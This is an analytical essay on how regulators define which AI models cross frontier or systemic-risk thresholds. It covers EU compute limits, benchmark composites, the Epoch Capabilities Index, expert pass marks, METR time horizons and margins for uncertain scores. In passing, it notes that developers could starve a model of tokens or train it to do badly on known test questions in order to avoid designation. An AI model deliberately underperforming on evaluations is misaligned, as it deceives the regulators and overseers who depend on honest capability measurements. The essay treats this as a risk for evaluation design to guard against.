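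*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that a compute threshold can miss small systems embedded in critical infrastructure while covering large models that society hardly depends on. De Mooy calls computation "a screen, not a definition of risk", which seems fair. Flagging some harmless models is acceptable if somebody then looks at them more closely, but missing a dangerous one is worse because it may never be reviewed.

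### The European dispute over 10^25

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model with "high-impact capabilities". Regulators can assess these capabilities with benchmarks, but they presume that every model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

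The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. The EU therefore uses a fixed number to identify a group that keeps changing, and the number fits the group less well each year.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

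The European Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on 2 August. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

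### How many models will cross the line?

The best-known forecast is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They expected the world's total computation for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided this share among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for about 90% of training computation. They then drew models at random from each size class until the models had used up the computation assigned to that class, and ran this simulation 1,000 times.

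They also forecast what would happen under a relative rule that covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The table gives their median forecasts. The yearly figures for the fixed thresholds come from subtracting each year's total from the next year's.

| Rule | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
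| Above 10^25 FLOP, new that year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, new that year | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for 2028 are wide, running from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 45 to 148 above 10^26, and from 7 to 35 under the relative rule.

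If the forecasts are right, raising the European threshold tenfold would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, but by the end of 2028 there would be 81 models above the new threshold. The Commission would have to keep raising the threshold to hold the number of models steady.

Kumar and Manning give running totals for the fixed thresholds but yearly counts for the relative rule, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. For 2028, they compare a running total of 165 models with 15 new models under the relative rule, but the matching yearly count for the fixed threshold is 48. Even 48 a year would be a lot for a unit of 36 people. Some of those models would fall outside the Act because their developers won't offer them in Europe, but the forecast also leaves out companies that modify existing models, and the Act may cover some of those companies.

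The relative rule also appears steady partly because of the simulation's assumptions. The simulation gives models near the top the same share of computation every year and draws the largest model's share from the same range, so the number of models near the top changes little. But in the database the forecast relies on, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, then fell to 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The median estimate for 2024 is 31, because the largest run that year was no bigger than the largest in 2023, which gave other developers time to catch up.

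Kumar and Manning tested their method by "forecasting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every true count. This is weak support because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. They also estimated that there were 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and the actual count was 24. This is somewhat better evidence, though they had used the data to set the size of that year's largest model.

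The choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether the danger comes from the amount of computation or from a model's position relative to the frontier. If one developer trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, a relative threshold could exclude a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even though that is fifty times the current European threshold. A regulator with limited staff might accept this, but one that considers such models dangerous in themselves should not.

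### Definitions based on the leading models

Some definitions refer to capability directly but measure it against other models. Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced. Under a strict reading, it could cover only models as capable as the leading one.

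The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". Brundage and colleagues, who quote this definition, propose nearly the same rule for deciding which AI systems should have outside audits. They count any general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best.

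The number of models these rules cover depends on how fast the leader is improving and how closely the others follow. In the invented example below, the best model a year ago scored 100 on a capability index, and ten models exist today.

| The past year | Today's scores | At least 90 | Within 2 points of the leader | No more than a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 120 to 84, 4 points apart | 8 | 1 | 6 |
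| Rapid progress | 140 to 104, 4 points apart | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Slowdown | 105 to 69, 4 points apart | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Slowdown while rivals catch up | 105 to 100.5, half a point apart | 10 | 5 | 10 |

A model is no more than a year behind if it scores at least 100. (The Forum's version would exclude a model with exactly 100, because a frontier model has to outperform the older ones.) Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope, as happens in the third row. But rivals can also catch up during a slowdown, and in the fourth row all ten models qualify, so a regulator couldn't plan its staffing on the assumption that a slowdown means less work.

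Rapid progress also makes models lose frontier status without becoming any less capable. All ten models in the second row count as frontier now, but in a year the bar will be 140 and nine of them will fall below it.

The choice of scale doesn't matter much for these time limits, because they depend only on whether a model beats the best one from a year ago. Every estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was under a year, so the dispute over it would have mattered under a six-month rule but not under a 12-month one. The evaluator still has to combine many benchmarks into one index, and a different weighting could move a borderline model across the limit.

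Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition could miss a system trained on specialised data, which might be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest that thresholds for particular risks could supplement the general one. They also explain that regulators more often use computation, revenue or spending because these proxies, though imperfect, are easier to administer, and companies can predict whether they will meet the threshold.

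Hacker and colleagues question limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models. Ordinary models that many people use can also do widespread damage through manipulation, discrimination and false information. Their objection is strong for harms that depend mainly on how many people use a model, but weaker for skills that only the best models have, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. Even those skills spread to cheaper models within months.

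### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

Applying Article 3(64) requires a way to measure "match or exceed". Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed one for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Their proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

They begin by choosing benchmarks that are well known, cheap to run and still hard enough to separate the best models. They suggest six: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and parts of SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench (longer software and machine learning tasks). A benchmark counts as too easy once the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

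They then combine the results into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mixture of scores along which the models differ most. They demonstrated it on 33 models and the first four benchmarks. The main mixture accounted for 69% of the variation between models. With each result written as a fraction, the formula was:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

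The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which scored 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that high.

To save money, a developer would run the tests in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and neither would one that scored below 40% on GPQA-Diamond and below 45% on MATH. These cut-offs would not have wrongly excluded any of the nine models.

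Every six months, the regulator would review the benchmarks, the testing instructions and the threshold. The review could raise the threshold enough to exempt some models from duties that had applied to them. The right reference model can change quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o for February 2025, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Their 33 models included an early version of o1, and with that as the reference, only two models would have qualified instead of nine.

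### Which distortions remain

The method avoids the main faults of ranks and percentiles. Developers could release fifty weak models without moving any existing model across the line, as long as the regulator kept the weights fixed. Recalculating the weights should have little effect, because the four benchmarks counted almost equally once their scores were adjusted for spread. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simple average of the four scores as an easier alternative, and it puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o.

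The reference model also makes it easier to replace old tests. When a benchmark becomes too easy, the regulator can run the reference model on a new one to set a threshold at the same level of ability, as long as the model can still be run.

A more serious problem is that models cluster near the threshold. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. Three or four more correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-Diamond test, or about 1.6 percentage points, would have closed the gap. The typical chance error on a test of that length is about 3.5 percentage points for models at this level, so Mistral's duties would have depended on a difference that the test was too short to measure.

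Hobbhahn and colleagues call the method "clearly sufficiently robust", but their evidence is about the order in which it ranks models. They added random errors to the benchmark results and compared the new order with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical. With errors of typically 2.5 percentage points, tau was 0.97, which means only 9 of the 528 pairs of models had swapped places.

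A high tau doesn't show that models stayed on the same side of the threshold. Errors of 2.5 points on each of the four benchmarks give the combined score an error of about 0.13. If the threshold stays at 0.99, Mistral Large has about a one-in-three chance of crossing it by luck, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the model just above GPT-4o, has nearly a one-in-five chance of dropping below it. A better test of robustness would count how many models crossed the threshold.

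A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the threshold in a gap between scores. The widest gap among the top models is between Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 1.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.78, and errors of this size would rarely move a model across it. Six models would then qualify. But a gap in one month's list of models has no connection with danger, and new releases could soon fill it.

Percentages are also still an uneven measure of capability. A rise from 95% to 98% on HumanEval adds as much to the combined score as a rise from 50% to 53%, although it is about eight times as large in log-odds. The combined score therefore understates differences between models near the top of an easy test. CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that parts of the proposed set, such as GPQA-Diamond, already need replacing.

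A weighted average also lets strength in one subject make up for weakness in another, and none of the six benchmarks tests dangerous skills directly. This fits a definition based on general capability, but the result cannot replace a test of, say, whether a model can help make biological weapons.

Poorly run tests can also produce wrong scores. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, came 31st of the 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this fault and describe the example as a proof of concept. But a developer who wanted to avoid designation could deliberately give a model too few tokens. The researchers suggest that regulators specify exactly how to run each test, and that a regulator's own result should override the developer's if it is substantially higher. They also expect developers to worry about their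 reputations, since customers see the same benchmarks. That incentive is probably stronger for a company selling a leading model than for one whose model is just over the threshold.

### The "similarly safe" rule in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a reference model to set how much testing a new model needs. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified evaluators.

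A developer can skip some of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, apart from a "negligible" margin of error. The code does not give a number for "negligible".

This rule depends only on the order of scores, so no change of scale can affect it, but the margin matters a great deal. Suppose a new model and the reference model are equally capable and take ten independent tests. Without a margin, the new model has an even chance of scoring higher on each test, so its chance of not scoring higher on any of them is about one in a thousand. With a margin of two standard errors on each test, its chance of staying within the margin on all ten is about 79%. A very small margin would make the exemption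 almost useless, while a large one could exempt a model that is more capable than the reference.

Small increases could also add up, as they could under Anthropic's policy, if a developer compared each new model with the last exempted model instead of the last fully evaluated one.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government also designates frontier models, but it has not told the public how. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks,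 consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies.

Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose which partners get early access. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence to release a model.

The designation itself, however, is not voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The government may tell developers the results "as appropriate", so a company might not know that the NSA has assessed its model.

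The White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics either. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents, and the government handed over 132 pages in September. Nearly everything of interest in them was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question of which models the framework covers as unanswered.

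Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the threshold is absolute or relative. The order's wording allows the NSA to designate any model that can break into a well-defended network without help, any model that matches a particular reference model, or the best few models on its benchmark.

The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold could matter for models like Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench when the leading American models averaged 76%. A fixed threshold of 30% would cover it, but a rule limited to models within 20 points of the leaders would not. As models' cyber skills improve, a fixed threshold would cover more of them, including open-weight ones. A relative threshold would cover a steadier number, but could exclude a model that would have caused alarm a year earlier.

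Governments have reasonable grounds for keeping these tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, a risk that Hobbhahn and colleagues also saw in public benchmarks. Publishing a detailed cyber test might also show foreign governments and criminals which weaknesses the government knows about and which attacks worry it most.

The main arguments for a public criterion concern fairness and planning. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. A developer also can't properly challenge a decision without knowing the standard behind it. Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that only large companies had read the framework and that open-source developers had largely been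 left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published.

De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified and suggests following the example of export controls. For decades, the US government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that trigger its rules while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish the kinds of cyber ability that make a model "covered" and keep the test questions secret.

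Publishing the threshold but not the test questions seems better, because the arguments for secrecy apply mostly to the questions. A school can tell its pupils the syllabus and the pass mark without showing them the exam. One drawback is that a developer could aim to finish just below the threshold, but developers can already do that with the published compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York. Even if the government kept the threshold secret, it could settle the most basic uncertainty by stating whether a model's designation depends on how other models perform.

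## What would a sounder threshold measure look like?

A government needs a score that shows whether a model is above or below its threshold, even if the threshold is secret. Ranks and percentiles do this badly when the comparison group changes, and a single benchmark soon becomes too easy. Evaluators can instead combine many benchmarks into one scale, ask experts to choose a pass mark, or measure ability in a familiar unit such as hours of human work. In each case, they also need a rule for uncertain scores near the threshold.

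### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic has adapted to track its own progress, puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α_b, determines how fast scores rise as capability increases. CAISI's one-parameter statistical model doesn't include this slope, and it uses results on individual tasks, while the ECI uses whole benchmark scores.

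Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty and still behave quite differently. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

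The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Like Bradley-Terry ratings, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every C and D changes nothing. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

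ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

In the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, GPT-5 had 2.65 and OpenAI's o3 had 2.51. The formula gives o3 a score of about 147, which matches a later table from Epoch AI.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score. The older Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The two models that fix the scale have no interval, because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

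An official could not simply write "ECI 168" into a rule, because a model's score can change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, and by November the same model had 169. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method by then, but that moved the stronger models by only about one point on average. Epoch AI warns that scores may also shift as results for other models and benchmarks arrive. A rule could avoid this by freezing one version of the index, or by using a reference model's score as the threshold and recalculating it together with the score of the model being assessed.

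Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight of the benchmarks in October, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

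A single number also hides differences between skills. Astra's score of 166 combined 170 in mathematics with 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber skills.

### Are the intervals really equal?

Epoch AI calls the ECI linear and explains that a ten-point rise should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The equal intervals depend on the S-shaped logistic curve assumed in the formula.

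Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, so the gaps are equal. Now replace every capability C with e^C and every difficulty D with e^D. The models move to about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the second gap becomes 2.7 times the first. If C′ and D′ are the new values, the formula becomes:

expected score = C′^α / (C′^α + D′^α)

Both scales give every model the same expected score on every benchmark, so no test result could favour one over the other. Frederic Lord, who wrote the story about football numbers, made this objection to IRT scales in the 1970s. An analyst who prefers the first scale does so because its formula is simpler.

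The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists have assumed that abilities are quantities, like lengths, without testing whether they are. Abilities might be merely ordinal.

Followers of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch reply that in the one-parameter model, the ratio between two people's odds of answering correctly is the same on every question, so the comparison doesn't depend on which questions the tester picks. They also connect the model to a mathematical theory that derives equal intervals from the order of results alone, if that order meets certain conditions. Michell answers that the spacing then comes from random error, because if the abler person always succeeded and the other always failed, the results would show only who was abler.

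The Rasch school has a good case for checking that the model fits the data before trusting the scale. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, does this for its aviation English test and finds an acceptable fit. But a good fit doesn't answer Lord's objection, because the rescaled version of the model would fit just as well.

The reply is also a weaker defense of the ECI than of CAISI's scale, because ECI slopes differ between benchmarks. A model at 140 should do better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should do worse, so even which benchmark is harder depends on the model's ability. When an IRT model fits perfectly, an AI model's estimated ability should be the same whichever items it took, a property that Stata's manual calls invariance. The ECI is only roughly invariant. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress ranged from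 0.43 to 0.64 units a year on the original paper's scale.

A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% explained the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve did, with one version accounting for 86% of the variation and the other for 87%. On a single benchmark, a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 85% to 95% are equal steps under the straight line, but under the S-curve the second is about three times as large.

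The choice of curve matters most for safety margins and forecasts. An analyst could calculate these with both curves and, if the results differ, use the more cautious one.

### Pass marks chosen by experts

An evenly spaced scale would still not show where danger begins. Examiners face a similar problem with pass marks, and often ask a panel of experts to set them. In the Angoff method, each panellist imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. Each panellist's estimates add up to an expected score, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the pass mark.

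For an AI threshold, the borderline candidate would be a model only just capable enough to need new safeguards. Suppose a cyber test has 100 tasks, 20 of each kind, and three security experts make these estimates:

| Kind of task | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a known flaw | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Write a working exploit | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Take over one machine | 70% | 60% | 50% |
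| Spread to a second machine | 55% | 40% | 25% |
| Stay undetected for a day | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Expected score out of 100 | 68 | 56 | 47 |

The average is 57, so models that complete at least 57 tasks would need the safeguards. Expert C is the most cautious, because C thinks a model could be dangerous while failing more than half the test. If these three are a random sample of qualified experts, the pass mark has a standard error of about 6 tasks. With twelve experts who disagreed as much, the standard error would be about 3 tasks.

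The bookmark method starts by listing the tasks from easiest to hardest, usually with difficulties from item response theory. Each panellist places a bookmark after the last task that the borderline model would have a good chance of completing, by convention two in three. On CAISI's scale, a model has a two-in-three chance of completing a task 120 points below its rating. If the last task before the bookmark has a difficulty of 900, the threshold is 1020. With the same bookmark, it would be 900 under a 50% convention and 1141 under an 80% convention. Panellists should move the bookmark to compensate for a change of convention, but to compensate exactly they would have to judge small differences in probability well.

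None of the published frameworks and laws discussed so far names either method as the source of a threshold. The Joint Research Centre's proposal sets its threshold at the level of a reference model, which requires no panel but does not indicate how dangerous a model is. A panel would also have to explain its judgements task by task, so outsiders could see where the experts disagreed.

Panels disagree, and although American states commonly use them to set pass marks for school tests, those marks vary widely from state to state. AI models may be harder to judge than schoolchildren, because nobody has as much experience with borderline dangerous models as teachers have with borderline pupils, and because a model may succeed at a hard task while failing an easy one.

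Experts who understand the hardest tasks are also scarce. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that as models improve, only the hardest questions still distinguish between them, and the cost of writing those questions rises at an increasing rate. A panel would need the same few experts to set its pass mark.

The test may also leave out what makes an attack harmful. A model could write excellent exploits in a laboratory but fail against defenders who respond. Or it could fail the test when working alone but be very useful to a criminal who can do the parts it can't. A panel can set a sensible pass mark for the tasks in the test, but that won't help if the test has the wrong tasks.

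### Hours of human work

A pass mark of 57 tasks means little to a minister who hasn't seen the test. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, time. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

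Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which means it had an even chance of completing work that would take a person that long. METR (2026) explains that this doesn't mean the model can work alone for that long, since models usually finish much faster than people.

The unit is clear, but the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If safeguards began at eight hours, these intervals would not show whether either model had crossed that threshold. Much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models alike, so METR can be more confident about which of two models has the longer horizon than about the length of either.

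In March, METR (2026) described a suite of only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The result of a rule that requires 80% reliability could therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* was probably too pessimistic in arguing that the true 80% horizons were about ten times shorter than METR's. Its reasoning was that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones pull success down. In the comments, people familiar with METR's method replied that its curve already reflects much of that variation, and the author admitted having misdescribed it. A statistician who works with METR got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's in an analysis that separated tasks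 people had completed from tasks whose length was only estimated.

Those estimates are a serious weakness for long tasks. According to the same statistician, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. When METR had both an estimate and a measured time for a task, perhaps 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

Newer models make the problem worse. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above Opus 4.5. If that relationship still held, its horizon would be about 134 hours, or more than three working weeks. If three people each completed 30 tasks of that length, they would need about 12,000 hours in total, or six years of full-time work for one person. The relationship may well have changed, but the calculation shows why METR cannot just add a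 few longer tasks.

A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on everyday computer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Both models came out after Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks. A law that required safeguards at an eight-hour time horizon would therefore have to specify the type of task.

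The choice of growth curve also makes forecasts uncertain. The reanalysis of METR's data fitted four, and all four matched the past equally well. One with steady exponential growth put the average date for a one-month horizon at September 2028, and one with accelerating growth put it at November 2027. A developer who needs a year to prepare safeguards would have to decide which curve to plan for.

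### When models outgrow the tests

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. On ARC-AGI, going from 140 to 150 on the ECI raises the expected score by 47 percentage points. By the same formula, going from 160 to 170 raises it by only about 4 points, from 95% to 99%, and a few faulty questions could hide that whole difference.

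Esposito and Zhang describe the usefulness of a question with a simple formula:

usefulness = closeness of its difficulty to the frontier × (1 − exposure)

Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models have already seen or prepared for the question. Even a secret question is of little use if nearly every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong. Esposito and Zhang therefore want testers to keep refreshing a protected pool of questions while publishing the procedures.

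A saturated test can show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not that it is below a high one, which a developer has to establish to avoid new safeguards. METR had this problem with Claude Mythos 5.

Without hard tasks, the estimate can depend on assumptions about tasks nobody ran. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The available tests gave an estimate of 150 minutes, but they contained too few long tasks to show where the model begins to fail. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Either figure might be reasonable, but if the threshold were one hour, the choice between them would determine whether Astra crossed it.

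### Deciding when the score is uncertain

Suppose new safeguards are required at a rating of 1000, and a model's estimated rating is 985 with a standard error of 15. The estimate is one standard error below the threshold, so there is about a 16% chance that the true rating is above 1000. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that the standard error includes every important source of error, and that the evaluator had no other information about the model.

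A rule that only compared the estimate with the line would not require safeguards for the model, whose estimate is 985. A cautious rule would treat the line as crossed unless the evaluator was 95% sure that it wasn't. The margin would then be 1.645 standard errors, or about 25 points, so safeguards would begin at an estimate of about 975 and the model would need them.

The right margin depends on what mistakes cost. A false alarm puts unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model, which costs the developer money and may annoy its customers. A missed alarm leaves a dangerous model without protection. If p is the chance that the model is over the line, requiring safeguards is the cheaper choice when:

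p × cost of a missed alarm > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

| A missed alarm costs | Require safeguards if p is above | Estimate that triggers them (error 15) | Estimate that triggers them (error 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 50% | 1000 | 1000 |
| 4 times as much | 20% | 987 | 994 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 981 | 990 |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 975 | 988 |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 965 | 983 |

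At 985, safeguards are worthwhile if a missed alarm is more than about 5.3 times as bad as a false one. The officials who write the rule need only a rough ratio, not exact values for each error, and publishing it would let others debate it. The 95% rule implies a ratio of 19, which may be too low for a threshold meant to prevent mass deaths.

In the table, missing the line by one point counts as much as missing it by a hundred. Risk usually rises more gradually. If either mistake gets worse in proportion to the distance from the line, safeguards trigger at about 983 instead of 975 for a ratio of 19.

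The last column of the table also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because a smaller error lets a model get closer to the line before safeguards begin. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's actual ECI score was 144.4, with a 90% interval of 142.3 to 146.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, but its interval ran from 140.5 to 157.8. A 95% rule would use the top of the 90% interval, since the true score has a 5% chance of being higher. If the line were GPT-5's score of 150, the rule would treat Qwen3-Max as over the line but not Opus 4.1, even though Qwen3-Max has the lower estimate. Alibaba could probably avoid this by submitting the model to more tests.

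But the standard error must include more than random error. If the choice of benchmarks adds an independent error of 20 points to the original 15, the total standard error is 25. The model at 985 then has a 27% chance of being above the threshold, and the 95% rule triggers at about 959.

Epoch AI's new method gives some of the probabilities directly. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison of models as one of the method's benefits. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. A rule that compares new models with a reference model could use such figures as they are. For example, the EU's exemption for "similarly safe" models could require a 95% chance that the new model is no more capable than the reference model on the relevant tests.

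The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress. The chance of a doubling was about even, so treating the threshold as met was the right choice if a missed alarm would do more harm than a false one.

Developers also need a margin for the time it takes to build safeguards. Suppose safeguards become compulsory at ECI 180 and take six months to build. A developer whose models improve by 14 points a year should start work on them at 173, or at about 170 with another three points for uncertainty.

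### The case for keeping ranks

Ranks are still better for some purposes. They need no assumption about spacing, so Lord's objection doesn't apply to them. *Messier* (2026) fitted a one-parameter model to its own collection of AI agents' results and compared the resulting scale with the ECI. The two scales used different benchmarks, so their numbers weren't comparable, but the order of the models was, with a rank correlation of 0.84 over 74 models. This is good evidence that both scales reflect something general, though many neighbouring models could still swap places between them.

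Matching percentiles can convert a threshold from one scale to another. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, used a threshold of 12 ECI points in one of its measures. It found the threshold's percentile among the papers, then repeated the analysis using the same percentile on two other scales, which was 94.7 points on Arena's Elo scale and 5.0 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The match holds only for that set of papers, but it let the audit check its results without claiming that the three scales were evenly spaced.

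Ranks also limit the effect of a single faulty score. Suppose six models score 100, 96, 95, 93, 91 and 80, and a test error then raises the leader's score to 150. A rule that covers every model within ten points of the leader would go from covering five models to covering one, while a rule that covers the top five would still cover the same models.

Ranks also update automatically. A top-five rule never needs a committee to raise the threshold, whereas the European Commission has been slow to revise its compute threshold. If an agency has enough staff to examine five models properly, a rank gives it a workload it can plan for. The review should include every model that could plausibly be among the top five.

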